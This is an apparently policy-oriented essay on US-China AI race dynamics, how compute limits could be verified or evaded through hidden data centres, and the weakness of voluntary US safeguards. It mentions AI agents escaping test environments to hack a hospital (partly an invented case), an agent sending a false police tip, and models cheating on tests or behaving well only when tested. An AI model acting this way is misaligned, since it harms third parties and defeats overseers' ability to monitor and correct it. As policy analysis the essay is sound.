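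The two games differ mostly in how dangerous it is to race. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma included a 30% chance that racing, by either country or both, ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone would then be worth 2.8 on average (70% of 4), less than the 3 for joint caution. Racing together would be worth 1.4, and being the only cautious country 0.7. This is the order of preferences in the assurance game. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 25%.

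Both tables treat the two countries as equals, but Trump's point was that they are not. A president confident of winning might value a race in which both countries move fast at 3.5, above the 3 for joint caution. With those values, an agreement would be a bad bargain for the United States even if China fully complied.

This is probably the best case for Trump's position, but it holds only if the danger is small and the lead is large. With the same numbers, a chance of disaster above one in seven brings the value of the race below 3. The argument therefore depends at least as much on his belief that the danger was a hoax as on his belief about the lead.

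### How much caution a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model an AI race, including the size of the lead, in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

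The model also includes enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, while at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower won't try to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without prompting the follower to overtake.

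The model doesn't measure the lead in months. To convert it, suppose that taking every precaution would delay a developer by 12 months compared with taking none. A six-month lead is then Δ = 0.5. If enmity is 0.75, the highest safety level the leader can choose without risking defeat is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, which leaves a one in three chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of just under 0.3. The follower would prefer that to a victory for the leader, which would be worth only 0.2 to it.

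| Lead | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.75 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 9 months | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is awkward for Trump because he had ruled out slowing down. If the United States really were a year or more ahead, it could take every precaution and still win without Beijing's help. That would be a reason to do without an agreement, but Trump was not proposing to use the lead for safety. With a lead of three to six months, the United States has much less time for precautions on its own and more to gain from an agreement.

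An agreement need not end the American lead either. If both countries accept full safety in this model, the more capable one still wins, and the risk falls to zero. China also gains unless *e* is 1, in which case it gets nothing from a safe American victory and has no reason to sign. China would also be tempted to cheat, especially if the American lead were short. In the model's terms, Salib's warning that Beijing will not accept permanent second place means that China's *e* is high.

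Because the safe level is Δ/*e*, halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. Amodei's plan to widen the lead through export controls could therefore undo some of the safety it was meant to add, if the controls also convinced Beijing that an American victory would be intolerable. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader who learns that its rival is right behind it has a strong reason to cut corners. In the model, this is a reason to keep capabilities secret, but not safety methods.

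The percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because the model assumes that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. It also assumes that the race has a single finishing line and that capabilities stay fixed throughout, so it leaves out distillation.

Two other simplifications in the model matter more for Trump's argument. First, it describes a race between teams rather than countries, and the top two teams in late 2026 were both American. In October Anthropic led OpenAI by one point on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model by 12. Anthropic could not use its 12-point lead over China to proceed more cautiously without OpenAI passing it, so the American lead makes AI safer only if the American companies first stop racing each other. Second, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a trailing team's AI system can also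 do harm, as can one from a team that nobody considers a contender. An escaped Chinese agent could shut down an American hospital however far ahead the American companies were, so the United States has an interest in Chinese safety regardless of the size of its lead.

### What each kind of cooperation would cost

A joint limit on development could end the American lead, depending on what the two governments limit. If they agreed not to train models above a certain level of ability, American companies would reach that ceiling and stop, and Chinese companies would catch up some months later. If both countries instead halved their pace, a gap of eight points would stay at eight points and take twice as long to cover. Amodei proposed a speed limit for the medium term, and Trump's worry about the lead is a better objection to a ceiling than to a speed limit.

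Sharing models, training methods or chips would plainly help China catch up, and this is what Trump most clearly refused.

Research on safety is harder to classify. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks for a country that works on safety with a rival. The work may advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival in particular, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. Of the four areas of work the paper assesses against these risks, shared protocols and research on verification look the most suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are among the riskier subjects, because they can involve sensitive national security information.

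A good test of whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon has to cover the hard steps, and a list of those steps is useful to a weapons programme. Two governments could still tell each other that they run such tests, how often, and what they do when a model fails, without sharing the test questions.

Incident notices pose even less risk to the American lead. A message that an American company's AI agent has broken into a Chinese network, and that the company has stopped it, would not help anyone train a better model. The risk rises only if the two governments go on to discuss how the agent got in.

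The obvious reply is that safety and capability overlap, so even an exchange about safety gives away some capability. There is good evidence for this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, grew partly out of safety research and became one of the techniques that made chatbots worth paying for. Something similar could happen with agents. Businesses hesitate to use an agent that might delete their files, so a method that makes agents obey instructions reliably would also help Chinese companies sell them. And researchers who don't have to develop a safety method themselves can use their scarce compute for something else.

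But the leak has to be large to outweigh the benefit, and for many safety topics it probably isn't. American researchers publish much of their safety work anyway, and the third edition of China's safety framework already describes models that cheat on tests and escape from test environments. Chinese engineers can learn about these failures without a government dialogue, but a dialogue might help them prevent such failures, and some of that help would also protect Americans.

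American officials made a similar judgement in the early 1960s about coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. They discussed the locks publicly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit something similar. The locks would not help Soviet missiles hit their targets. AI safety methods are seldom so separate from performance, so officials would have to judge each one individually, and some would be unsuitable to share.

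The American lead gives Trump a reason to be selective about cooperating with China, but his government has been less strict about chips than his argument requires. If compute keeps the United States ahead, the Nvidia chips that his government cleared for sale in May would help China catch up far more than an incident notice or a conversation about how to organise a red team.

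## Could each side check that the other kept an agreement?

An agreement to be cautious does little good if either country can break it without the other noticing. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, argued in the week before the summit that this was exactly the position with China. During the Cold War, he said on Fox News, the United States could check on the Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," the Associated Press quoted him as saying. He was playing on "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that President Reagan liked to repeat about arms control. His argument has four premises:

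1. The United States could check whether the Soviet Union kept its nuclear commitments.
2. It cannot check whether China keeps commitments on AI.
3. It does not trust China to keep them unchecked.
4. Signing anyway would "just hand the whole ball game to China".

Hardly anyone disputes that the United States and China distrust each other, but people disagree about how much this matters. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the substance of the talks would come only after the two sides had built trust. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argued that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes would not require trust. Washington and Moscow signed most of their Cold War treaties without trusting each other, which supports Wagman's argument.

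Sacks also said in June that the American lead was only six to nine months and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right, inspectors would have to find violations quickly, because finding one after a year would be too late.

### What Washington could check on Moscow

Sacks's account of history fits the late 1980s better than earlier decades. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States launched its first satellites designed to detect tests in space a week after the treaty took effect.

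The 1972 agreement on strategic missiles involved no inspections on the ground either. It froze the number of launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside the missiles. For about 25 years, the two governments mostly limited what they could already see. Then, in 1987, they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases and station inspectors at the gates of a missile factory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, credits new methods of verifying missiles with making that treaty possible.

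The 1972 convention against biological weapons, from the same period, supports Sacks's position. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing, but it would give up more by accepting a limit on AI.

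AI is also harder to check than missiles in one respect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, which has only one purpose, but it can't show whether the chips in a data centre are training a forbidden model or translating manuals.

### Counting chips and finding buildings

Checking on AI involves finding the large data centres and then learning what their chips are doing. Researchers concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, fit on a hard drive.

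New chips are fairly easy to track, for now. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle record every chip. Chips from China's own industry would be harder to track, because Beijing would have to let inspectors into the factories it is building to escape American controls.

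Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China under owners it has not identified, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would still be unaccounted for after further work.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre drawing 10 megawatts (MW) needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. In one test, an automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission. Aircraft can capture more detail, but China can keep them out of its airspace.

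### A training run that is hard to hide

Take a training run of 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), the level above which two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey would ban training altogether. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100. The run then takes

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds,

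or about 29 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs some 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, they draw about 400 MW. That is as much as a large aluminium smelter, or more than 300,000 American homes.

A site with 290,000 chips would be forty times the size that satellites reliably detect, so it would be very difficult to hide during construction and even harder to hide once it was running. Its owner could disguise it as a smelter, but analysts might notice that no ore arrived and no metal left. The chips would also be conspicuous, because they would equal about a quarter of the number that Epoch AI attributes to unidentified Chinese owners.

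*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) takes seriously the possibility that China could hide a data centre under the sea, partly because a Chinese company, Highlander, already runs small commercial ones on the seabed. The paper considers a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would need about 150 MW. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable and that sensors would probably not detect the warmer water.

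Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a data centre at sea. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 290,000 would have one about every ten minutes, and many repairs involve a person unplugging a cable or cleaning dust from a fibre. Only perhaps 20 to 30 ships could lay the power cable, and other countries can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a country that wanted to cheat would do better to build underground or in a disguised factory.

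Training slowly at a hidden site is a more promising way to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a deliberately hidden site of up to 100,000 H100s. Such a site would complete the same run in about 290 days, which is roughly how long Sacks estimated the American lead to be, but a site under the 10 MW limit would need 11 years.

### Runs that are easy to hide

The same arithmetic is less reassuring for smaller runs.

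| Operations | Chips for 100 days | Power | How it would look from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | A very large industrial site |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | A large data centre |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | A building with cooling like a hospital's |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | A few shipping containers |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their plan would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Satellites could not verify compliance with these limits, so the plan depends on first gathering the world's AI chips into monitored buildings and missing very few of them.

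Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. If they halved it each year, a model that needs 400 MW today would need 12.5 MW in five years, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites, so that 40 buildings of 10 MW could do the work of one 400 MW site. Harack and colleagues assume this will become possible with little loss of efficiency, so that their plans still work if it does.

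Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore doubt that any agreement could keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. They think governments can use verification to monitor the most advanced AI, so that they understand its newest abilities and prepare defences before everyone has those abilities.

Finished models are even harder to track. A trained model is a file, so satellites can't detect when someone copies it. Altering a model also takes far less computing than training it from scratch. By the same calculation, only 29 chips could perform 10²³ operations in 100 days. Anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can alter it privately, and no limit on new training runs would stop them.

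### Looking inside the data centre

Suppose China declares a data centre and reports that it trained a particular model there. According to Baker and colleagues, the Americans would need to establish that the report is true, that the model obeys the rules, that the chips did no other substantial work, and that no second data centre exists. A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these was easiest to fake, so the system is only as reliable as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six overlapping layers of verification, so that one can catch what another misses.

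In the first layer, the AI chips record their own activity. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, which can sign a record of what the chip has run. A related feature, confidential computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing it, and without the developer seeing the test. This would partly address Trump's worry about secrets. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried the technique in a pilot with Anthropic.

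But people keep breaking these features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security chip that had passed a demanding certification. An American inspector would also have little reason to believe a record signed by a Huawei chip, and a Chinese inspector might likewise doubt one signed by an Nvidia chip. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

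The second layer uses separate devices, called network taps, attached to the cables. For every piece of data that passes, the tap records a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from its hash, but any change to the data would change the hash. The inspector keeps the hashes while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where trusted computers repeat the work and check whether the results match what the operator claimed.

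*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that monitors the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and sends hashes of the traffic to an inspector. If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it. The design does not need a processor that both countries trust, because an optical splitter lets the operator read the same hashes the inspector receives and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Because the device monitors only external connections, it would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the data centre but would not directly reveal the run. It also would not detect hidden sites.

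Baker and colleagues' third layer consists of power meters and similar sensors. Inspectors would use the electricity readings to estimate how much computing the chips could have done, then compare this with the work the operator declared. They would also repeat random stretches of the declared training to check that the operator hadn't invented it. If the site in the example ran at full speed for 100 days but its owner declared only 8 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the work would be undeclared. Smaller amounts are harder to catch, because a 1% error in the estimate would leave room for a run of 10²⁵ operations, enough to break some of the proposed limits.

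The other three layers rely on people: whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and spies. They need no new technology, and governments have long experience of all three. Whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Anthropic's researchers resign in public and give interviews, but a Chinese engineer who reported a government project to American inspectors would take an enormous risk. So the Americans would probably have to rely more on intelligence, and they could not always show the Chinese, or anyone else, how they knew about a violation.

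Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, an article in The Indian Express. But the rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, and they give outside evaluators no continuing role during training. They might not cover a model built only for a company's own research or for the army. If Beijing promised to enforce a joint limit through its present rules, the promise would therefore leave out some of the models that would worry Washington most.

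### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues compared what governments could verify if they started immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They thought countries could already verifiably share knowledge about AI risks and pool resources for a common project, as long as they could tolerate some risk of misuse. Rules about what happens inside data centres were not verifiable when they wrote, in July 2025, but would be after the five years. They were less hopeful about detecting and responding to AI emergencies ("maybe"), and thought rules on AI weapons would remain difficult to check.

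Some parts would take less time. Taps and other separate devices might need only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install, according to Harack and colleagues. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them, persuade both governments that they contained no hidden functions, and replace much of the existing stock. The plan also calls for both countries to help build and guard a neutral data centre where the tests would run. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about timing and say only that states could "eventually" verify compliance.

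Since then, engineers have begun to build verification systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects from summer 2026. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeating the rack's work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has set up servers with H100 chips for a government-funded team of testers to attack. The testers control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes, so the project provides better evidence than a company's own demonstration. But a rack holds at most a few dozen chips, while a frontier data centre holds hundreds of thousands.

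The technology for checking an agreement still needs much work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) cites a recent plan for checking frontier training in which building network taps fast enough for a data centre's full traffic is one of the unsolved problems. Proving every training step mathematically also still takes a lot of computing power.

Sacks's opponents acknowledge that the tools are not ready. In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress, as Fortune (2026) reported. But they drew the opposite conclusion from Sacks and asked the American government to help develop the tools.

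Chinese researchers have shown some interest in how each side could check the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western authors, examines how the two countries might turn safety goals into claims that each could check, and how they could develop methods that both would trust. The paper is little evidence of what the Chinese government would accept, but scientists can usefully start before governments do. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed how to check it.

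In September 2026, it was fair to say that most limits on computing couldn't be verified, partly because no one had tried very hard to find a way. Waiting makes verification harder, because as algorithms improve, the runs that inspectors would need to find get smaller.

### Which agreements need how much checking

Sacks was arguing against a slowdown, which would need more verification than almost any other agreement the two governments could sign. The table below ranks the main options by how much verification they would need, from least to most.

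| Agreement | What each side would have to check | Possible in late 2026? | Does Sacks's objection hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That the other government reports what it knows | Partly, since victims often notice | Hardly |
| Exchanging methods of testing | That the advice is genuine and useful | Mostly, by trying it | Hardly |
| Safety tests before release | That the developer tested the model it released | Partly, by testing it again | In part |
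| A ban on very large training runs | That no hidden site exists and known sites obey | Sites mostly, their use hardly | In large part |
| Human control of military AI | How weapons and command systems work | Barely | Yes |
| A joint slowdown of AI research | Most large-scale computing, and many experiments | No | Yes |

Incident notices are at the top because a country gains very little by falsifying or withholding one. If Beijing concealed an escaped AI agent, the United States would be no worse off than without an agreement, and might well hear about the escape from the victim. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes modeling such exchanges on the talks that the two countries' armed forces already hold about safety at sea, which do not depend on trust either.

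The governments' ignorance may be a bigger problem than their dishonesty. The Slovenian newspaper Delo pointed out in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, and many of its best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

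Sacks might not object to this kind of agreement. In May he predicted that the two countries could find some common ground on AI, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, suggested another undemanding option, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". If each country works on safety at home because it wants to, neither loses much when the other does less than it said it would.

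A rule about testing models before release would be easier for the Americans to check than for the Chinese. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so American testers can download one and test whether it will help someone make a biological weapon. Chinese testers have much poorer access to closed American models, some of which their makers do not offer in China. Neither side could check models that the other's companies kept for internal use, and a dishonest developer might train a model to recognise a test and behave well during it.

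A ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations is harder to judge. Even without China's cooperation, satellites, chip records and spies would make it risky for China to build a secret site large enough to complete such a run quickly. But they would not show whether a known data centre was obeying the ban. To check that, Washington would need taps, meters or inspectors in Chinese data centres, and would have to accept them in American ones. Until those are in place, an American government would rely mainly on China's word about its declared sites, so Sacks would be right to object to a permanent ban. A short trial with mutual inspections at a few data centres would risk much less and help both sides find out whether the methods work.

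Governments sometimes sign agreements that they cannot check. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two leaders agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work. Such a promise may still be worth making if both armies already want to keep it, but it would be a poor model for rules that one side had a strong reason to break.

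Amodei's speed limit on AI-assisted research would be hard to verify. Inspectors would need to know about thousands of modest experiments as well as the occasional giant training run, and judge whether each one was helping to build a better model. An improved algorithm needs no new building and gives off no extra heat, so if China found one and kept quiet, the United States might learn of it only when a much stronger Chinese model appeared. By then, the American lead of six to nine months could be gone.

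## What do the voluntary safeguards require, and do they work?

Trump thought the United States could deal with the risks of AI through its own law enforcement and the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In practice, he was relying on the criminal law, the White House accord, and a voluntary government review of new models that he had ordered in June. American officials could check these promises much more easily than China's, because they can go to court for an American company's records. But neither the accord nor the June order requires a company to tell anyone outside it when its model has broken into somebody else's computers.

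### What the companies signed

The accord is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company, xAI, is part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were among those who attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made similar promises to President Biden in 2023.

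Each signatory promises to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that somebody fixes any faults.
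3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes these clauses almost in full. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the clause about hacking to the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed over the summer. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards.

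The accord says near the end that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* calls this the most interesting part, because Congress could treat the accord as a first draft of a law. Trump's signing it was notable because he had promised that same morning not to restrict AI, although the words "may" and "over time" don't commit him to anything.

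The accord has no penalties and puts no government agency in charge. It leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test and whether anyone will publish the results. It also doesn't specify how the board committee should respond to a serious problem, such as whether to stop a release. A company could hire a friendly consultancy for a week, keep the report private and still claim to have complied.

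### The government's review of new models

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May but pulled back because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

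The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the voluntary safeguards. It tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is above that threshold. Developers can ask for a decision on a model they are still building. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix their own security weaknesses before criminals get a similar one.

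Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gives officials access for one afternoon has still taken part. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would fall below it. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials can examine a model, but they get no new power to stop its release.

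Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and that the White House would not say whether it would release it. The White House briefed the leading companies three days later. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that its key terms, "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", had no clear definitions. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, even the developer's own staff may have only limited access to the model, which would be stricter than anything in the accord.

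People who otherwise agree on little objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, said that rules cannot protect the public if only the technology companies have read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". It is hard to tell which criticism is more accurate because the text has not been published.

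Thierer has one strong piece of evidence. On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan site, reports that Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut everyone out, after what the company described as about 90 minutes' warning. After this, AI companies may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review.

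### The Justice Department as a guardrail

On the day of the summit with Xi, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The June order gives that slogan some substance by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It lists the federal laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, and mentions AI agents by name.

These laws suit cases where a criminal sends an agent to steal bank details, but they fit accidents poorly. The main hacking law generally punishes people who intend to enter a computer without permission, and when an agent escapes from a test, there may be nobody who intended that. The department therefore offers reasonable protection against misuse but weak protection against accidents and loss of control, which had caused most of the alarm that summer.

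### A break-in during a test

In the invented Chengdu case, an American company's agent escapes from a hacking test and breaks into a hospital. Suppose the company has signed the accord and intends to submit the model for government review.

| Safeguard | What it should do | Who learns of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Keep the test offline, or raise the alarm when the agent gets out | Engineers running the test |
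| Internal team | Find the faulty connection beforehand, or have it repaired afterwards | Safety staff and managers |
| Outside auditor | Notice at the next audit that the alarm failed | The auditor |
| Board committee | Make sure the company fixes the problem | A few directors |
| Government review | Measure how well the finished model hacks | Officials, if the company tells them |
| Justice Department | Investigate a possible crime | Prosecutors, if somebody complains |

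The internal controls should catch the agent, ideally within minutes. If they fail, the accord's other safeguards mostly help to prevent the next accident. An auditor who visits once a year might not hear of the break-in for months, and bringing in outsiders also creates some risks. Nolan reported that when a Meta model got onto the internet during a test last summer, Irregular, an outside firm, had made the mistake.

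The government review comes too late, because the company is still testing the model and will submit it only when it is almost ready for release. Officials would then study the model's abilities but might not ask how the company had tested it.

Neither the accord nor the order requires anyone in the table to tell the hospital or the American government. The lack of a duty to tell the government is a serious problem for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about a break-in that an American company has not disclosed.

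The White House has since spoken as if companies had such a duty. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying people and repairing the damage was "not optional" and called it a "critical national security obligation", the Los Angeles Times reported. The White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies.

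Some states have rules with more force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions state laws on reporting critical incidents and an Illinois requirement for safety audits. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety policy. That is small compared with the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped to reach when it sold shares to the public, but it is more than any penalty under the accord. A break-in at a Chinese hospital might or might not meet a state's definition of a critical incident. Trump tried to remove some of the few binding rules that might apply when he signed an order in December 2025 to block state AI regulation.

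If the company does nothing, the faulty connection stays in place, and the next model, which will probably be better at hacking, goes into the same test environment. The public would then have to learn what happened from the victim, a whistle-blower or a journalist.

### Arguments about self-policing

Kat Duffy, who runs an AI team at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Standard that the accord was an attempt to "give the impression" that the government was listening while it continued to treat regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, was more hopeful, and saw a shift towards admitting serious safety concerns and the need for the government and the companies to coordinate more closely.

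They may both be right. Three days before the signing, Trump was mocking people who predict that AI will kill everybody. He then signed a document about biological threats and models that hack without permission. That was a real change in what he was willing to say, but not in what any company has to do.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, liked the idea of outside auditors but wanted them to report to an independent federal agency instead of to Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. According to the National Law Review, though, an auditor chosen by the company can still do useful work, and companies in finance and many other industries rely on such audits.

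The comparison with finance supports Khanna's argument more than it supports the accord. A listed company chooses and pays its own auditor, but American law defines what makes that auditor independent. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress also created a body in 2002 to inspect audit firms. The accord adopts the auditor and the board committee from this system but has no equivalent of the inspectors.

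Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worried that even outside evaluators would come under pressure from the companies that hire them. A dispute at OpenAI in early October shows how hard such pressure can be to judge from outside without an agency to investigate. Three researchers said the company had fired them, and complained that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

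David Sacks, the Trump adviser, argued that the accord did have penalties, because securities law and other existing laws would punish a company that ignored problems its auditors had found. The argument has some merit. A written warning from an auditor makes it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about a problem, and a company about to sell shares has to be careful about what it hides.

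Safety advocates replied that these laws apply only after harm is done, The Standard reported. Securities law also protects investors, not the patients in Chengdu. If the break-in cost the company little money, its shareholders would have little to complain about. Some companies might respond to Sacks's argument by hiring auditors who put less in writing.

Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models. Europe will soon provide some evidence on this approach, since its strict new liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His willingness to rely on remedies after the event makes more sense given his view of the danger. He told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the fears were "becoming a panic", and someone who expects small accidents can accept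 waiting for the courts to deal with them.

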